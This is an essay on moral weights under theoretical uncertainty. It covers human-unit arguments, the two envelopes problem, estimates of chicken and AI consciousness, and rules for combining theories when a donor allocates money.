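One commenter on MichaelStJules's essay used to accept his argument but gave it up after thinking about scale. In the commenter's example, a robot that feels nothing wants to know how bad injuries are. It interviews people, builds a theory from their answers, and correctly works out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. God then tells the robot that a stubbed toe is worth −1 hedon on an absolute scale. The number means nothing to the robot, which would have been no more surprised to hear −0.001. God could even let the robot feel a pain of −0.001 hedons and claim that this is what a stubbed toe is like, and the robot would have no reason to doubt it.

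The commenter thinks that theories of welfare leave the same gap. A theory might imply that ten active pain receptors cause ten times as much suffering as one, without specifying how much one causes. Each theory is therefore compatible with whatever amount of pain a person feels when they stub a toe. The commenter infers that feeling the pain doesn't show that two theories assign it the same amount. Someone who already had a reason to think that humans suffer five times as much if theory B is true as if theory A is should still think so after stubbing a toe.

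The proportional and squared laws for neuron counts give one such reason. Suppose a brain needs at least a million neurons to feel anything, and a brain of exactly that size feels the same pain under both laws. A human then suffers 86,000 times as much under the squared law as under the proportional law. A chicken has about 221 million neurons, so a donor with equal credence in the two laws would have to spare about 150,000 chickens to do as much good as sparing one human. If k were 1, the number would be about 780.

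MichaelStJules replied that people aren't in the robot's position, because they value their own pain and the theories are attempts to explain it. He would therefore hold the badness of a stubbed toe constant across the neuron theories. He compared this to the change from Newton's account of gravity to Einstein's. Both accounts were meant to explain the same observations, so physicists could use those observations to compare them.

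The gram was originally defined as the mass of a cubic centimetre of pure water at the temperature of melting ice. People could have used ordinary water instead, without specifying a temperature. The unit would have been vague, but they could have used it straight away and made it more precise later. A person's own pain could serve as a rough unit in the same way.

Whether the objection works depends on what we learn from feeling a pain. Suppose we learn its absolute amount, and the donor finds that the pain of a stubbed toe is −1 hedon. If that amount had an 80% chance under theory A and a 20% chance under theory B, a donor who began with equal credences should now be 80% confident in A. But the pain is −1 hedon whichever theory is true, so k is 1. If −1 were equally likely under both theories, the donor's credences would stay the same and k would still be 1.

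The objection is stronger if feeling a pain reveals only how it compares with other experiences. If all of a person's feelings, including remembered ones, had been five times as intense, the person would have made the same choices and given the same reports. So nothing they have noticed rules out that their feelings are five times as intense if B is true. A hedonist can reply that a difference nobody could notice is not a difference in how bad an experience feels. That view is reasonable, but k is then 1 because of what the hedonist means by an amount of pain, and stubbing a toe provides no evidence for it.

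The exchange ended without agreement. MichaelStJules conceded that people's experiences don't determine a unique scale, and the commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics of the objection. But both would set k to 1 for Karnofsky's animal-inclusive and human-centric views, because those views differ about chickens and give no reason to think that human welfare differs. They disagree about theories that seem to give a reason for some other value, such as the neuron theories. In that case, the reason depends on the pain of a brain with a million neurons, which no donor has ever felt.

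### Which human experience?

People may be unsure how their different kinds of experience compare. Suppose someone thinks a certain pain is equally likely to be half or twice as bad as the frustration of a considered preference, such as a wish to finish writing a novel. If we fix the badness of the pain at 1, the badness of the frustration is either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25. If we instead fix the badness of the frustration at 1, the badness of the pain averages 1.25. The problem of the elephants and the human therefore also arises within one person's life.

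MichaelStJules raised this difficulty for his own proposal. At most one of the two experiences can have the same value in both cases, and he expects the arguments for choosing either to be weak. He has the same trouble with pains alone, since he is unsure how the pains he has felt compare and doubts that there is a precise fact about it.

The difficulty is fairly small for two pains that a person has actually had. Take the earlier example in which a severe burn is twice as bad as a broken leg if IIT is true and three times as bad if GWT is true. Suppose the donor has equal credence in these theories, and a hen's broken leg is 0.1 times as bad as a human's on IIT and 0.4 times as bad on GWT. With the human's broken leg as the unit, the hen's injury is 0.25 times as bad as the human's. With the burn as the unit, the human's broken leg is worth ½ on IIT and ⅓ on GWT, and the ratio is

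(0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × ⅓) / (½ + ⅓) = 0.22.

Switching the unit from one human pain to the other makes little difference here because the theories nearly agree about how the two pains compare. People who have had both injuries would also lose confidence in a theory that made the burn a thousand times as bad. No one can check the ratio between a human's pain and a hen's in this way, so switching from human to hen units can change the result much more.

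The check works less well for comparing a pain with a frustrated preference, because people disagree about how much each matters even when they have had both. MichaelStJules suggests doing the whole calculation separately for each reference experience. A donor who can estimate how the reference experiences compare can then combine the results in a weighted sum. Otherwise, the donor needs another way to divide resources between them.

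Some conclusions hold whichever experience is the unit. Let H be what a human has at stake and C what a chicken has at stake, both measured against the same reference experience. Suppose neither is negative and, for every positive amount x, the chicken is at least half as likely to have x/100 at stake as the human is to have x:

P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ ½ × P(H ≥ x).

Then

E(C) ≥ ½ × 1/100 × E(H) = 0.005 × E(H).

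This is because the human's expected value is the area under a graph of the probability that the human has at least x at stake, plotted against x. The chicken's graph is at least as high as a copy of the human's shrunk to half the height and a hundredth of the width, so the chicken's expected value is at least 0.005 times the human's.

For example, suppose the unit is a twisted ankle, and a human's injury is equally likely to be as bad as 10 or 100 twisted ankles, an average of 55. The chicken's injury has an even chance of being a hundredth as bad as the human's, and otherwise isn't bad at all. Its average is ½ × 0.55 = 0.275, or 0.005 times the human's. A donor who accepts the condition for every reference experience should give a chicken at least this weight, whichever of those experiences is the unit.

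There is a matching upper limit, which holds under two conditions. The chicken must have at most an even chance of having anything at stake. Also, for any amount, its probability of having at least a tenth of that amount at stake must be at most half the human's probability of having at least the full amount at stake. The chicken's expected value is then at most ½ × 0.1, or 0.05, times the human's.

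The condition is easier to accept for pain than for considered preferences. MichaelStJules cites a 1995 experiment by Carey and Fry, in which pigs learned to press one lever repeatedly when a drug made them anxious and to alternate between two levers when they weren't. The pigs then responded the same way when other things made them anxious. In similar studies, rats treated the effects of an anxiety-inducing drug like those of drug withdrawal, a hangover, a nearby predator or defeat by a rival. These animals may have something like a general concept of feeling bad, and a preference could be based on that concept. However, animals might be able to learn these responses without being aware of the anxiety, and MichaelStJules knows of no similar study of birds.

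A reference experience also has to matter on every theory the donor is considering. Nick Laing, a commenter on Shiller's essay, brought up an example in which hedonism is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, a health programme for humans produces 1 unit of value and an animal welfare programme produces 500. If it is false, the health programme produces 1,000 units and the animal welfare programme produces 1. The health programme then has the higher expected value, at 500.5 units compared with 250.5.

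Shiller points out that these numbers make the animals' pain count for much less if hedonism is false. If the rival view instead values pain as much as hedonism does and adds personal flourishing, the animal programme is worth 500 on both views, and the health programme is ahead by only 500.5 to 500. Flourishing couldn't be the unit here, because it is worth nothing on hedonism.

A view on which something else is enormously valuable can still dominate the result. Linch, another commenter, worried about a view on which virtue is worth 10,000 times as much as pleasure. Even at 1% credence in that view, virtue would be worth 100 times as much as pleasure in expectation. Shiller thinks a theory on which there are more reasons to act should carry more weight, and that anyone who dislikes the consequences should consider a different way of making decisions under uncertainty.

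### Memory and other people

People choosing between charities usually have to judge intense pain, such as that of a broken leg, from memory. A commenter on MichaelStJules's essay admitted to not knowing, while writing, what intense pain felt like. Suppose a broken leg is equally likely to be half as bad or twice as bad as the donor remembers. If the remembered pain is the unit, the actual pain averages 1.25 units. By this reasoning, everyone should assume that their memory understates pain, because more is at stake if it does.

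Comparisons between people lead to a similar mistake. Suppose Anna and Ben have each broken a wrist, and each has one dose of painkiller. Anna thinks Ben's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as bad as hers, so she expects a dose to do 1.25 times as much good for him as for her. Ben thinks the same about her. If they are both altruistic, they will swap doses even if a tenth of each dose spills on the way. The spill would leave them both with less pain relief, although neither has any evidence that the other is in more pain.

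They could avoid this by using a unit that doesn't depend on who is calculating. For example, they could set the average pain of a broken wrist across all people to 1. Until Anna learns something that sets her apart from other people, she should expect her own pain and Ben's to be 1 each, so she has no reason to swap. The player with the two envelopes avoids a similar error by measuring the amount in each envelope as a share of the total.

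The donor can deal with memory in a similar way, by comparing what people with broken legs report at the time with what they report later. This may show whether memories tend to err in one direction, though it won't show exactly how bad the injury was. MichaelStJules accepted most of the points about memory and other people, but still thinks it is defensible to measure everything against one's own experiences, as long as one uses several of them.

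An average over species would be much harder to use than an average over people. To work out the average pain of a broken leg across humans and hens, the donor would already have to know how a hen's pain compares with a human's.

### Experience that nobody reports

The donor's unit is a pain that a person notices and can report. A human brain may also contain experiences that the person never reports, and some of its parts might be conscious and have their own pains. MichaelStJules thinks these parts should count as additional beings. His unit includes only the welfare that people can ordinarily access and report, because people don't take these parts into account when they judge how bad pain is.

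This doesn't change the unit, but it may change how much is at stake for a human. A human has about 389 times as many neurons as a chicken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a human brain contains 388 extra subsystems, each of which suffers as much from the broken leg as a hen does from hers. If the hen's pain is 0.22 in human units, they would add 388 × 0.22, or about 85. The human's expected total is then 1 + 0.1 × 85 = 9.5, so a hundred hens count for about 2.3 humans instead of 22.

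Counting overlapping groups of neurons as separate beings could produce far larger numbers. A chain of ten neurons contains 55 connected groups, while a network in which all ten are directly connected contains 1,023. With 20 neurons, the figures are 210 and more than a million. If the number of conscious groups grew this quickly, one whale with more neurons than a human could outweigh every living person, even if we had only a small credence that every group should be counted.

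MichaelStJules finds that absurd. He is fairly confident that a whole brain and the same brain minus one neuron are both conscious, but he doesn't think they should count as two beings. He considers this a moral question about how to count, and thinks it would be fanatical to choose where money should go based on a tiny credence in such a method.

The three theories provide other reasons not to count so many conscious subsystems. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only the most integrated of several overlapping groups of neurons is conscious, so a brain and the same brain minus one neuron can't both count. IIT does allow several conscious groups that don't overlap, although most of them would have very little experience. On GWT, a brain without one neuron would usually contain the same broadcast. A separate conscious subsystem would need its own workspace on GWT and its own model of attention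 on AST.

A workspace brings together the results of many specialised processes, so few groups of neurons are likely to have one. MichaelStJules similarly argues that the brain carries out the functions that seem to matter only after it has combined and interpreted a great deal of information. He therefore thinks the number of subsystems is unlikely to rise in proportion to the number of neurons. But an unlikely possibility can still matter, since a 10% chance was enough to reduce the hens' weight by a factor of nearly ten in the example above.

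IIT also allows a single conscious system to feel more than it can report, whereas GWT allows no pain outside the workspace. On AST, a person can be aware of a pain only if their brain's model represents them as aware of it. So only IIT, of the three theories, allows a person with a broken leg to suffer much more than they notice.

Let u be the unnoticed pain under IIT, as a multiple of the noticed pain. The human's total pain is then 1 + u if IIT is true and 1 if either of the others is. Suppose the hen's total pain under IIT is still a tenth of the human's, and the donor again has a credence of 0.2 in IIT, 0.5 in GWT and 0.3 in AST. The hen's expected pain relative to the human's is

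(0.2 × 0.1 × (1 + u) + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.2 × (1 + u) + 0.8).

This is 0.22 if there is no unnoticed pain, 0.20 if u is 1, and 0.14 if u is 9. It never falls below 0.1, because that is the hen's share if IIT is true. So in this example, a hundred hens count for at least ten humans, however much pain goes unnoticed.

The donor may not want to count unnoticed pain at all, especially if they share Muehlhauser's doubts about the seconds before he noticed his twisted ankle. It is harder to dismiss the case of someone who insists that everything is fine while suffering badly at some level. A donor who counts such suffering can still use a reported pain as the unit, but has no good way to estimate u, because the evidence about human pain comes largely from what people report.

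### When aliens use the same method

So far, only humans have chosen the unit. A commenter on Shiller's essay, titotal, asks what happens if the other species can do the same calculation. In titotal's example, a human spaceship meets an alien one, and an accident sends a member of each crew drifting into space. Their crewmates can save only one, and the human is slightly closer.

To keep things simple, titotal assumes that a being's worth is proportional to its number of neurons. The human crewmate thinks there is a 50% chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. In human units, the alien's expected worth is

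0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025.

The human crewmate concludes that they should save the alien. The alien crewmate does the same calculation in alien units and concludes that they should save the human. titotal thinks this is clearly wrong because the situation is symmetrical, so both crewmates should value the human and the alien equally and save whoever is closer. titotal adds that if the method fails for aliens, it is probably giving the wrong answer for chickens and elephants too.

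Shiller grants that the result is a bit weird but doesn't think it is clearly wrong, because each side has evidence that the other lacks. He also defends the calculation with a bet that costs $1. It pays $0.10 with a probability of 25%, $1 with a probability of 50% and $10 with a probability of 25%, so it is worth $3.025 on average. The bet seems just as attractive if the payout depends on how many neurons aliens have, with the same probabilities. Shiller then raises the stakes to the value of a life, and finally makes the prize an alien's life. Someone who would take the bet for money but values the human and the alien equally has to explain at which step the expected value stopped being a guide.

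titotal objects that every solution to the two envelopes problem shows that switching is a mistake. That is true of a player who hasn't looked inside either envelope. Shiller's point is that a player who has looked inside one may have good reason to switch, depending on how much is in it. People know what human experience is like, so they have, in effect, looked inside one envelope.

Suppose the pain of a broken leg can be measured on an absolute scale, and one species feels it twice as strongly as the other. The two amounts are equally likely to be 1 and 2, 2 and 4, or 4 and 8, and either species is equally likely to have the larger amount. Before anyone has felt anything, the expected pain is 3.5 for each species. The table shows what a human should conclude after breaking a leg.

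| Human's pain | Alien's possible pain | Alien's expected pain | Whose pain is worse in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | The alien's |
| 2 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | The alien's |
| 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 | The alien's |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | The human's |

The human should favour the alien in most cases but not all. If humans helped the alien whatever their own pain was like, the loss in the last row would exactly cancel the gains in the others. If the human's pain is 2 and the alien's is 4, each will expect the other's pain to be worse. Only the human will be right, but both will have reasoned correctly from their evidence.

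### A predictable loss

Favouring the other species can also seem wasteful. Owen, a commenter on MichaelStJules's essay, imagines people who reason about what is best before they know whether they are human or alien. They then find out, remember their experiences, and give something up to help the other species more. If humans and aliens are equally likely to end up in this position, the world would predictably be better if nobody did this.

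Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Shiller's essay, gives an example in which this leads to a sure loss. A human who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain is about to help an alien. The alien is equally likely to matter half as much as a human, the same amount, or twice as much. The person has no reason to prefer either species, so they accept a penny to help a human instead. Their memories then return, and they use their own experience as the unit. Measured this way, the alien is worth about 1.17 humans on average, so they pay two pennies to switch back. They end up helping the alien, as they had first planned, but with a penny less. They could have foreseen this, so Finnveden calls it irrational.

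Shiller replies that the loss depends on implausible prior probabilities, which are those the person assigns before having the experience. The loss requires the alien to be worth more than the human in expectation whatever the human's pain turns out to be, which isn't so in the last row of the table. One way to guarantee this is to make the alien's expected pain larger from the start. If the human's pain is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, and the alien's is always equally likely to be half or twice as much, the expected pain is about 2.3 for the human and 2.9 for the alien. The person should then favour the alien from the start and turn down the penny.

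The other way is to spread the probability over infinitely many amounts so that each has a probability of zero. But such priors are known to produce predictable losses even in problems unrelated to two envelopes.

Finnveden agrees that a prior would solve the problem but says he has never seen anyone use one. If using one made sense, writers on moral weights should ask readers how good or bad they would have expected conscious experience to be, and have them compare that with their own experience. A reader whose experiences were stronger than expected would have evidence that humans matter more, relative to animals, than they had thought. Finnveden suspects that nobody tries this because it doesn't make sense. Like Tomasik, he thinks that how much to value humans and animals is an ethical question, and that there are no common units to have a prior over.

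The robot had the same difficulty, because it had no reason to expect a stubbed toe to be worth −1 hedon rather than −0.001. Shiller's reply assumes that pains have absolute amounts, which a person could be right or wrong about before feeling any pain. A donor who accepts this assumption can also answer the robot objection, because once they feel a pain, its amount is the same under every theory. But besides setting k to 1, they also have to ask what the strength of their own pain implies about the strength of a hen's.

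A hedonist who denies that there are absolute amounts needs a different reply to Finnveden. MichaelStJules argues that people are never in the position Finnveden describes. They feel pain before they think about how much it matters, so they use human units from the start and never accept the penny. He also thinks humans and aliens have slightly different concepts of suffering, because each species bases its concept on its own experiences. They can therefore disagree about whom to help without either being irrational, just as a hedonist can disagree with someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter. He would expect them to agree much more if they could share their experiences.

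He also has an answer for someone who doesn't know which species they belong to. They can use their own stubbed toe as the unit, whichever species they are. Suppose they are equally likely to be human or alien, and expect the other species' stubbed toe to be 1.25 times as bad as their own. A human's stubbed toe then has an expected badness of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.25 = 1.125, and so does an alien's. They have no reason to prefer helping one species over the other, although their preference will still change when they find out which one they belong to.

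Owen thinks people should resist this change, and gives an example from charity. Two people believe that one of two programmes, bednets or deworming, is twice as good as the other, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. One person studies bednets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10% more effective at the work they studied. Each now knows how good their own programme is and expects the other to be 1.25 times as good. This outweighs the 10% advantage, so they both switch programmes and their expertise is wasted.

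They could avoid the waste by agreeing to stay where they are, and MichaelStJules thinks that humans and aliens could make a similar trade. Owen asks what they should do if they cannot communicate later, and would want them to commit in advance to not switching. MichaelStJules is reluctant to commit to a choice he will later regret. But he sees some appeal in doing so, because someone who has studied bednets knows that they would have found evidence in favour of bednets if they had studied deworming instead.

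A donor can't trade with hens. MichaelStJules thinks the symmetry is weaker for hens anyway, because a hen presumably has no opinion about how much human welfare matters. titotal replies that the argument for human units is about how much beings suffer, so it shouldn't matter whether they can do the calculation. This seems right, because Anna and Ben's mistake would be no smaller if Ben were a baby who couldn't reason about Anna's pain.

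The symmetry problem affects a choice more when the other being might suffer more than a human. In titotal's example, 2.5 of the 3.025 comes from the 25% chance that the alien has ten times as many neurons. The donor's estimate of 0.22 for a hen has no such component, because the hen's pain is less than the human's on all three theories. If a being might feel thousands of times as much as a human, even a small credence in that possibility could determine the result in human units. The donor would then need to know whether human pain is near the upper end of what is possible, and nobody has proposed a way to find out.

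## How can one choose between beings when the theories disagree?

Rethink Priorities has handled disagreement between theories in two projects. The Moral Weight Project estimates how much welfare different animals can have, and the Digital Consciousness Model estimates how likely various systems are to be conscious. A donor needs both kinds of estimate and a rule for combining them.

### What existing assessments combine

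The Moral Weight Project compares the welfare ranges of farmed animals with a human's. It assumes hedonism and treats features of an animal's brain and behaviour as evidence of how strongly it feels. One model might estimate the range from brain size, and another from how an animal reacts to things it dislikes. The researchers are unsure which features an animal has and what each one indicates, so they run the calculation many times with different assumptions and pool the results. Their median estimates are 0.332 for chickens and 0.515 for pigs, on a scale where a human's welfare range is 1.

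Every model assigns 1 to a human and 0 to not existing as a subject of welfare. Converting between the models' scales requires two shared points, so these values let the researchers average across models. The value of 1 is an assumption, justified by the argument for using a human as the unit, and no result of the project could confirm or refute it.

To calculate an expected value, a donor also needs the average rather than the median. If three of five equally likely models put a chicken at 0.1 and the other two put it at 0.9, the median is 0.1 but the average is 0.42. And the evidence is weaker for animals more distantly related to us. Play may be better evidence of feelings in a chicken than in a fruit fly, because a chicken's brain has more in common with ours.

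*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, including IIT, GWT and AST. Some are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each perspective specifies which general features, such as attention or self-modelling, are evidence of consciousness and how strong that evidence is. The model infers these features from 206 more specific indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds. Experts estimated how likely each indicator was to be present in chickens and in large language models. The team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

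The calculation starts from a probability of 1/6 that a system is conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. If a feature is three times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one, finding it triples the odds to 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%. The table shows the median results when all 13 perspectives have equal weight. It also shows roughly how many times as likely the evidence as a whole is if the system is conscious as it is if the system isn't.

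| | Probability of consciousness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these probabilities, because they depend heavily on the starting value of 1/6, which the team chose partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They are more confident in the order of the four systems and in the direction of the evidence for each. The figure for humans is only 0.85 because the model leaves out what people know from their own experience. The figure for chickens relies on only two expert surveys and varies widely by theory, from 0.2 on higher-order theories, which require a system to represent its own mental states, to 0.82 on a view that emphasises controlling a body to pursue goals.

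The model treats consciousness as either present or absent, so 0.47 is the probability that a chicken has any experiences, not the share of a human's welfare that it has. Shiller and colleagues allow that someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees might interpret the output as an expected degree of consciousness. Even that wouldn't be an amount of welfare, since a being can be highly conscious and feel neither good nor bad. Because a probability of 0.4 means the same thing on all 13 perspectives, the team can average across them without an exchange rate, and so the average can't supply one.

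To estimate a hen's expected welfare, the donor should multiply the probability that she is conscious by her welfare if she is, separately for each theory, and then average the results. Multiplying the average probability by the average welfare can give the wrong answer. Suppose two theories are equally likely. On one, a hen has an 80% chance of being conscious and would have a tenth of a human's welfare if she were. On the other, she has a 20% chance and would have half. Multiplying within each theory and then averaging gives ½ × (0.08 + 0.1) = 0.09. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is too high because the theory on which her welfare would be larger also gives her a lower chance of being conscious.

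Other frameworks from 2026 for uncertain AI consciousness use probabilities, thresholds or kinds of state, but none gives an amount of suffering that a donor could compare across theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* combines credences about which level of description matters, such as behaviour or causal structure, into one probability of consciousness. Its illustrative results for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, matches levels of evidence to obligations, so developers would have to monitor a system's welfare if it showed stronger signs of good or bad feelings. Mikeda leaves a formula for weighing different kinds of evidence to future work. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that anyone can tell which side of a probability threshold a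 system is on. He would instead ask whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious.

### Expected value with a human unit

Suppose the donor can spare 100 humans, 1,000 hens or 400 pigs from a broken leg, or divide the money between them in any proportion. The credences are again 0.2 in IIT, 0.5 in GWT and 0.3 in AST. Under these theories, respectively, a hen's pain is again 0.1, 0.4 and 0 times a human's, and a pig's is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 times a human's. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the value of each option, counting one human spared a broken leg as 1.

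| | If IIT is true | If GWT is true | If AST is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 hens | 100 | 400 | 0 | 220 |
| 400 pigs | 200 | 200 | 80 | 164 |

The donor should spend everything on the hens. Moving a tenth of the money to the pigs would lose 22 units and gain 16.4.

This assumes that a human's broken leg is equally bad under all three theories. A donor who doubts this for AST can multiply its column by a factor k. The expected values are then 70 + 30k for the humans, 220 for the hens and 140 + 24k for the pigs. The hens are the best choice if k is below about 3.3, the pigs if it is between about 3.3 and 11.7, and the humans if it is higher. The donor only needs to know which of these ranges k is in.

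The donor can also set a lower limit on a hen's expected weight without knowing all her numbers. Suppose that, for every amount x, the hen's chance of having at least r times x at stake is at least q times the human's chance of having at least x at stake. Her expected weight is then at least r × q times the human's. The earlier limit of 0.005 is a special case of this rule.

In the donor's example, the hen has a 50% chance of having at least 0.4 at stake, while the human has 1 for certain. With r = 0.4 and q = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, close to the hen's full expected value of 0.22.

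The limit is useful because someone may be fairly sure that a hen has a decent chance of suffering at least a hundredth as much as a human, but have no idea how to fill in the rest of the table. However, the limit still depends on the exchange rate between theories. Suppose a human's pain is ten times as bad under AST as under the other theories. The human then has a 30% chance of having 10 at stake. To satisfy the condition with the same r and q, the hen would need a 15% chance of having at least 4, but the most she can have is 0.4. Her weight is 0.22 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 10), or about 0.06. The limit of 0.2 fails because humans have the most at stake under AST, where hens have nothing at stake.

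### Giving each theory an equal say

Someone who thinks there is no fact about k can try to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. The simplest method is the zero-one rule, which scores the worst option 0 and the best option 1 under each theory. Ted Lockhart defended a rule of this kind for moral theories by comparing it to counting every voter's vote equally.

Under IIT, the pigs score 1 and the other two options score 0. Under GWT, the hens score 1, the humans 0, and the pigs (200 − 100)/(400 − 100), or one third. Under AST, the humans score 1, the hens 0, and the pigs 0.8. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.30 for the humans, 0.50 for the hens, and 0.61 for the pigs. The donor should now help the pigs, which come first under IIT and second under both GWT and AST.

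The economist Amartya Sen objected that the zero-one rule is one of many rules that look equally fair. Another gives the worst option 0 and makes the values of all the options add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and show that the zero-one rule can give a theory far too much influence. They imagine Sophie, who has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits. On the utilitarian view, the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. If the zero-one rule covers all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the first view as all that agony is on the second. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the first view falls to 0.000001%.

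Their alternative equalises the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. The donor subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose one theory assigns 0 to 50 options and 10 to another 50, while a second theory assigns 0 to one of these options, 10 to another and 5 to the remaining 98. Both have a range of 10, but their standard deviations are 5 and about 0.7. Equalising the variance therefore makes the second theory's range about seven times as large as the first's, which prevents a view like Sophie's absolutism from dominating.

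MacAskill and colleagues give a geometric argument for this choice. A theory that assigns every option the same value never affects a decision, so the influence of any other theory depends on how far its values are from being equal. If a theory assigns two options −4 and 1, the nearest equal values are −1.5 and −1.5. Each of the theory's values is 2.5 away, which is also their standard deviation. Equalising this distance across theories therefore equalises their variance.

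In the donor's example, the totals with equal variance are −0.40 for the humans, 0.11 for the hens and 0.29 for the pigs. The pigs again have the highest total, although the hens have the higher expected value in human units.

Both rules rely on an unstated exchange rate. Under GWT, the best option is 300 units better than the worst, compared with 100 under IIT and AST. By treating these gaps as equal, the zero-one rule implies that a human's broken leg is three times as bad under IIT or AST as under GWT. Nobody has proposed a reason to believe that, and the factor of three comes only from which options happen to be available.

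Suppose the donor had a fourth option, paying someone to break the legs of 10,000 more hens, which is worth −1,000 under IIT, −4,000 under GWT and 0 under AST. Nobody would choose this option, but it widens the range under GWT to 4,400 while the range under AST stays at 100. A human's broken leg then counts 44 times as much under AST as under GWT. The scores become 0.95 for the humans, 0.92 for the pigs and 0.68 for the hens, so the choice switches to the humans. It also switches to the humans if the variance is equalised instead of the range. The expected values in human units don't change.

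One could avoid this by applying the rule to all possible decisions instead of the one at hand. The donor would then have to specify every possible option and how much each counts towards the variance, which is hardly easier than estimating k.

Andrew Sepielli's more basic objection to an equal say is that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. If little is at stake under a theory, it should have little influence. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where theories share a scale, and recommend equal variance only where they don't. A donor with good reason to set k to 1 between IIT and a realist version of GWT would discard that information by using either rule.

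### The geometric mean

The geometric mean also works without an exchange rate. For each option, the donor raises its value under each theory to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results:

G = v₁^p₁ × v₂^p₂ × v₃^p₃.

If a human's pain were ten times as bad under AST, every value in the AST column would be ten times as large. This would multiply every option's score by 10^0.3, or about 2, so the ranking would stay the same. This is an advantage over the ordinary average, where k can change the choice.

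The scores are 100 for the humans, 152 for the pigs and 0 for the hens. The hens have no value under AST, so they score 0 however small the donor's credence in it. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help much. If sparing all 1,000 hens is worth 1 under AST, their score is 50, and if it is worth 0.001, their score is 6. Between these two cases, the expected value only falls from 220.3 to 220.0. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to the numbers that matter least and the donor knows least about. It also can't score an option that does harm under one of the theories, because a fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number.

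### Dividing the money

The donor could split their resources among options instead of looking for a single best one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone with a 20% credence in a moral theory should spend 20% of their resources as it recommends. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

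In the example, a proportional split gives 20% of the money to the pigs (the best option under IIT), 50% to the hens and 30% to the humans. This spares 80 pigs, 500 hens and 30 humans. Its expected value is about 173 in human units, compared with 220 for spending everything on the hens. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, maximising expected value rarely leads to a proportional split, and then only by coincidence.

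Whether splitting the money is worth the loss depends on what the donor is uncertain about. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has wouldn't divide the dose between two drugs in proportion to the probabilities. A donor who cares about pain, whatever it turns out to be, likewise has no reason to split the money. Splitting makes more sense for someone who is torn between caring about broadcasts and caring about cause–effect structures and sees no way to compare the two.

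Splitting resources in proportion to credence can also go badly wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking either shaft completely saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both kills every animal, while leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, one on which all the animals count equally and another on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The first view favours saving the canaries and the second favours saving the giraffes, so a proportional split would partly block both shafts and kill all the animals. Leaving both open would save animals worth 18 out of a possible 20 on the first view and 9 out of a possible 10 on the second.

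A split can also waste money without harming anyone. If half a donation goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects may cancel out, even though supporters of both might have been happy to fund malaria nets instead.

To avoid such results, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that each theory has a delegate, who owns a share of the money proportional to the credence in that theory. The delegates may spend their shares separately or make a deal that each prefers to spending separately. If several such deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the one that maximises the product of the delegates' gains, a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash. For example, a deal that gives two delegates gains of 4 and 4 beats one that gives them 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12.

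A donor can combine this method with a common unit. Suppose the donor reads GWT as realist and is willing to compare it with IIT, but not with AST. One delegate then represents IIT and GWT together and owns 70% of the money, and the other represents AST and owns 30%. For the first delegate, the humans are worth 100, the pigs 200 and the hens (0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 400)/0.7, or about 314. If the delegates can't agree, the first spends its 70% on the hens and the second spends its 30% on the humans. The first delegate values this outcome at 250 and the second at 30.

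Now suppose they consider spending a share s of all the money on pigs and the rest on hens. The first delegate values this at 314 − 114s and the second at 80s. The second is better off if s is above 37.5%, and the first if it is below about 56%. Nash's rule chooses the share that maximises

(314 − 114s − 250) × (80s − 30),

which is halfway between those limits, at about 47%. The donor spares about 188 pigs and 531 hens. No money goes to humans, even though AST ranks them first, because the AST delegate gets 37.5 units from the pigs instead of 30 from the humans.

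The delegates never have to compare their units. If every value under AST were ten times as large, the product would be ten times as large for every possible deal, so the same deal would win. But the outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, as well as on the credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the proportional split as the fallback, which builds in the intuition they started from.

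Tomasik prefers bargaining to averaging, and on Reducing Suffering he describes the bargaining as taking place in a moral parliament of factions in his own mind. In another version, the delegates vote. In the example, a vote between the pigs and the hens would tie, since the delegates for IIT and AST prefer the pigs and together hold half the seats. Shifting one percentage point of credence would then decide where all the money goes. Bargaining avoids such jumps, and it takes into account how strong each theory's preferences are as well as their order.

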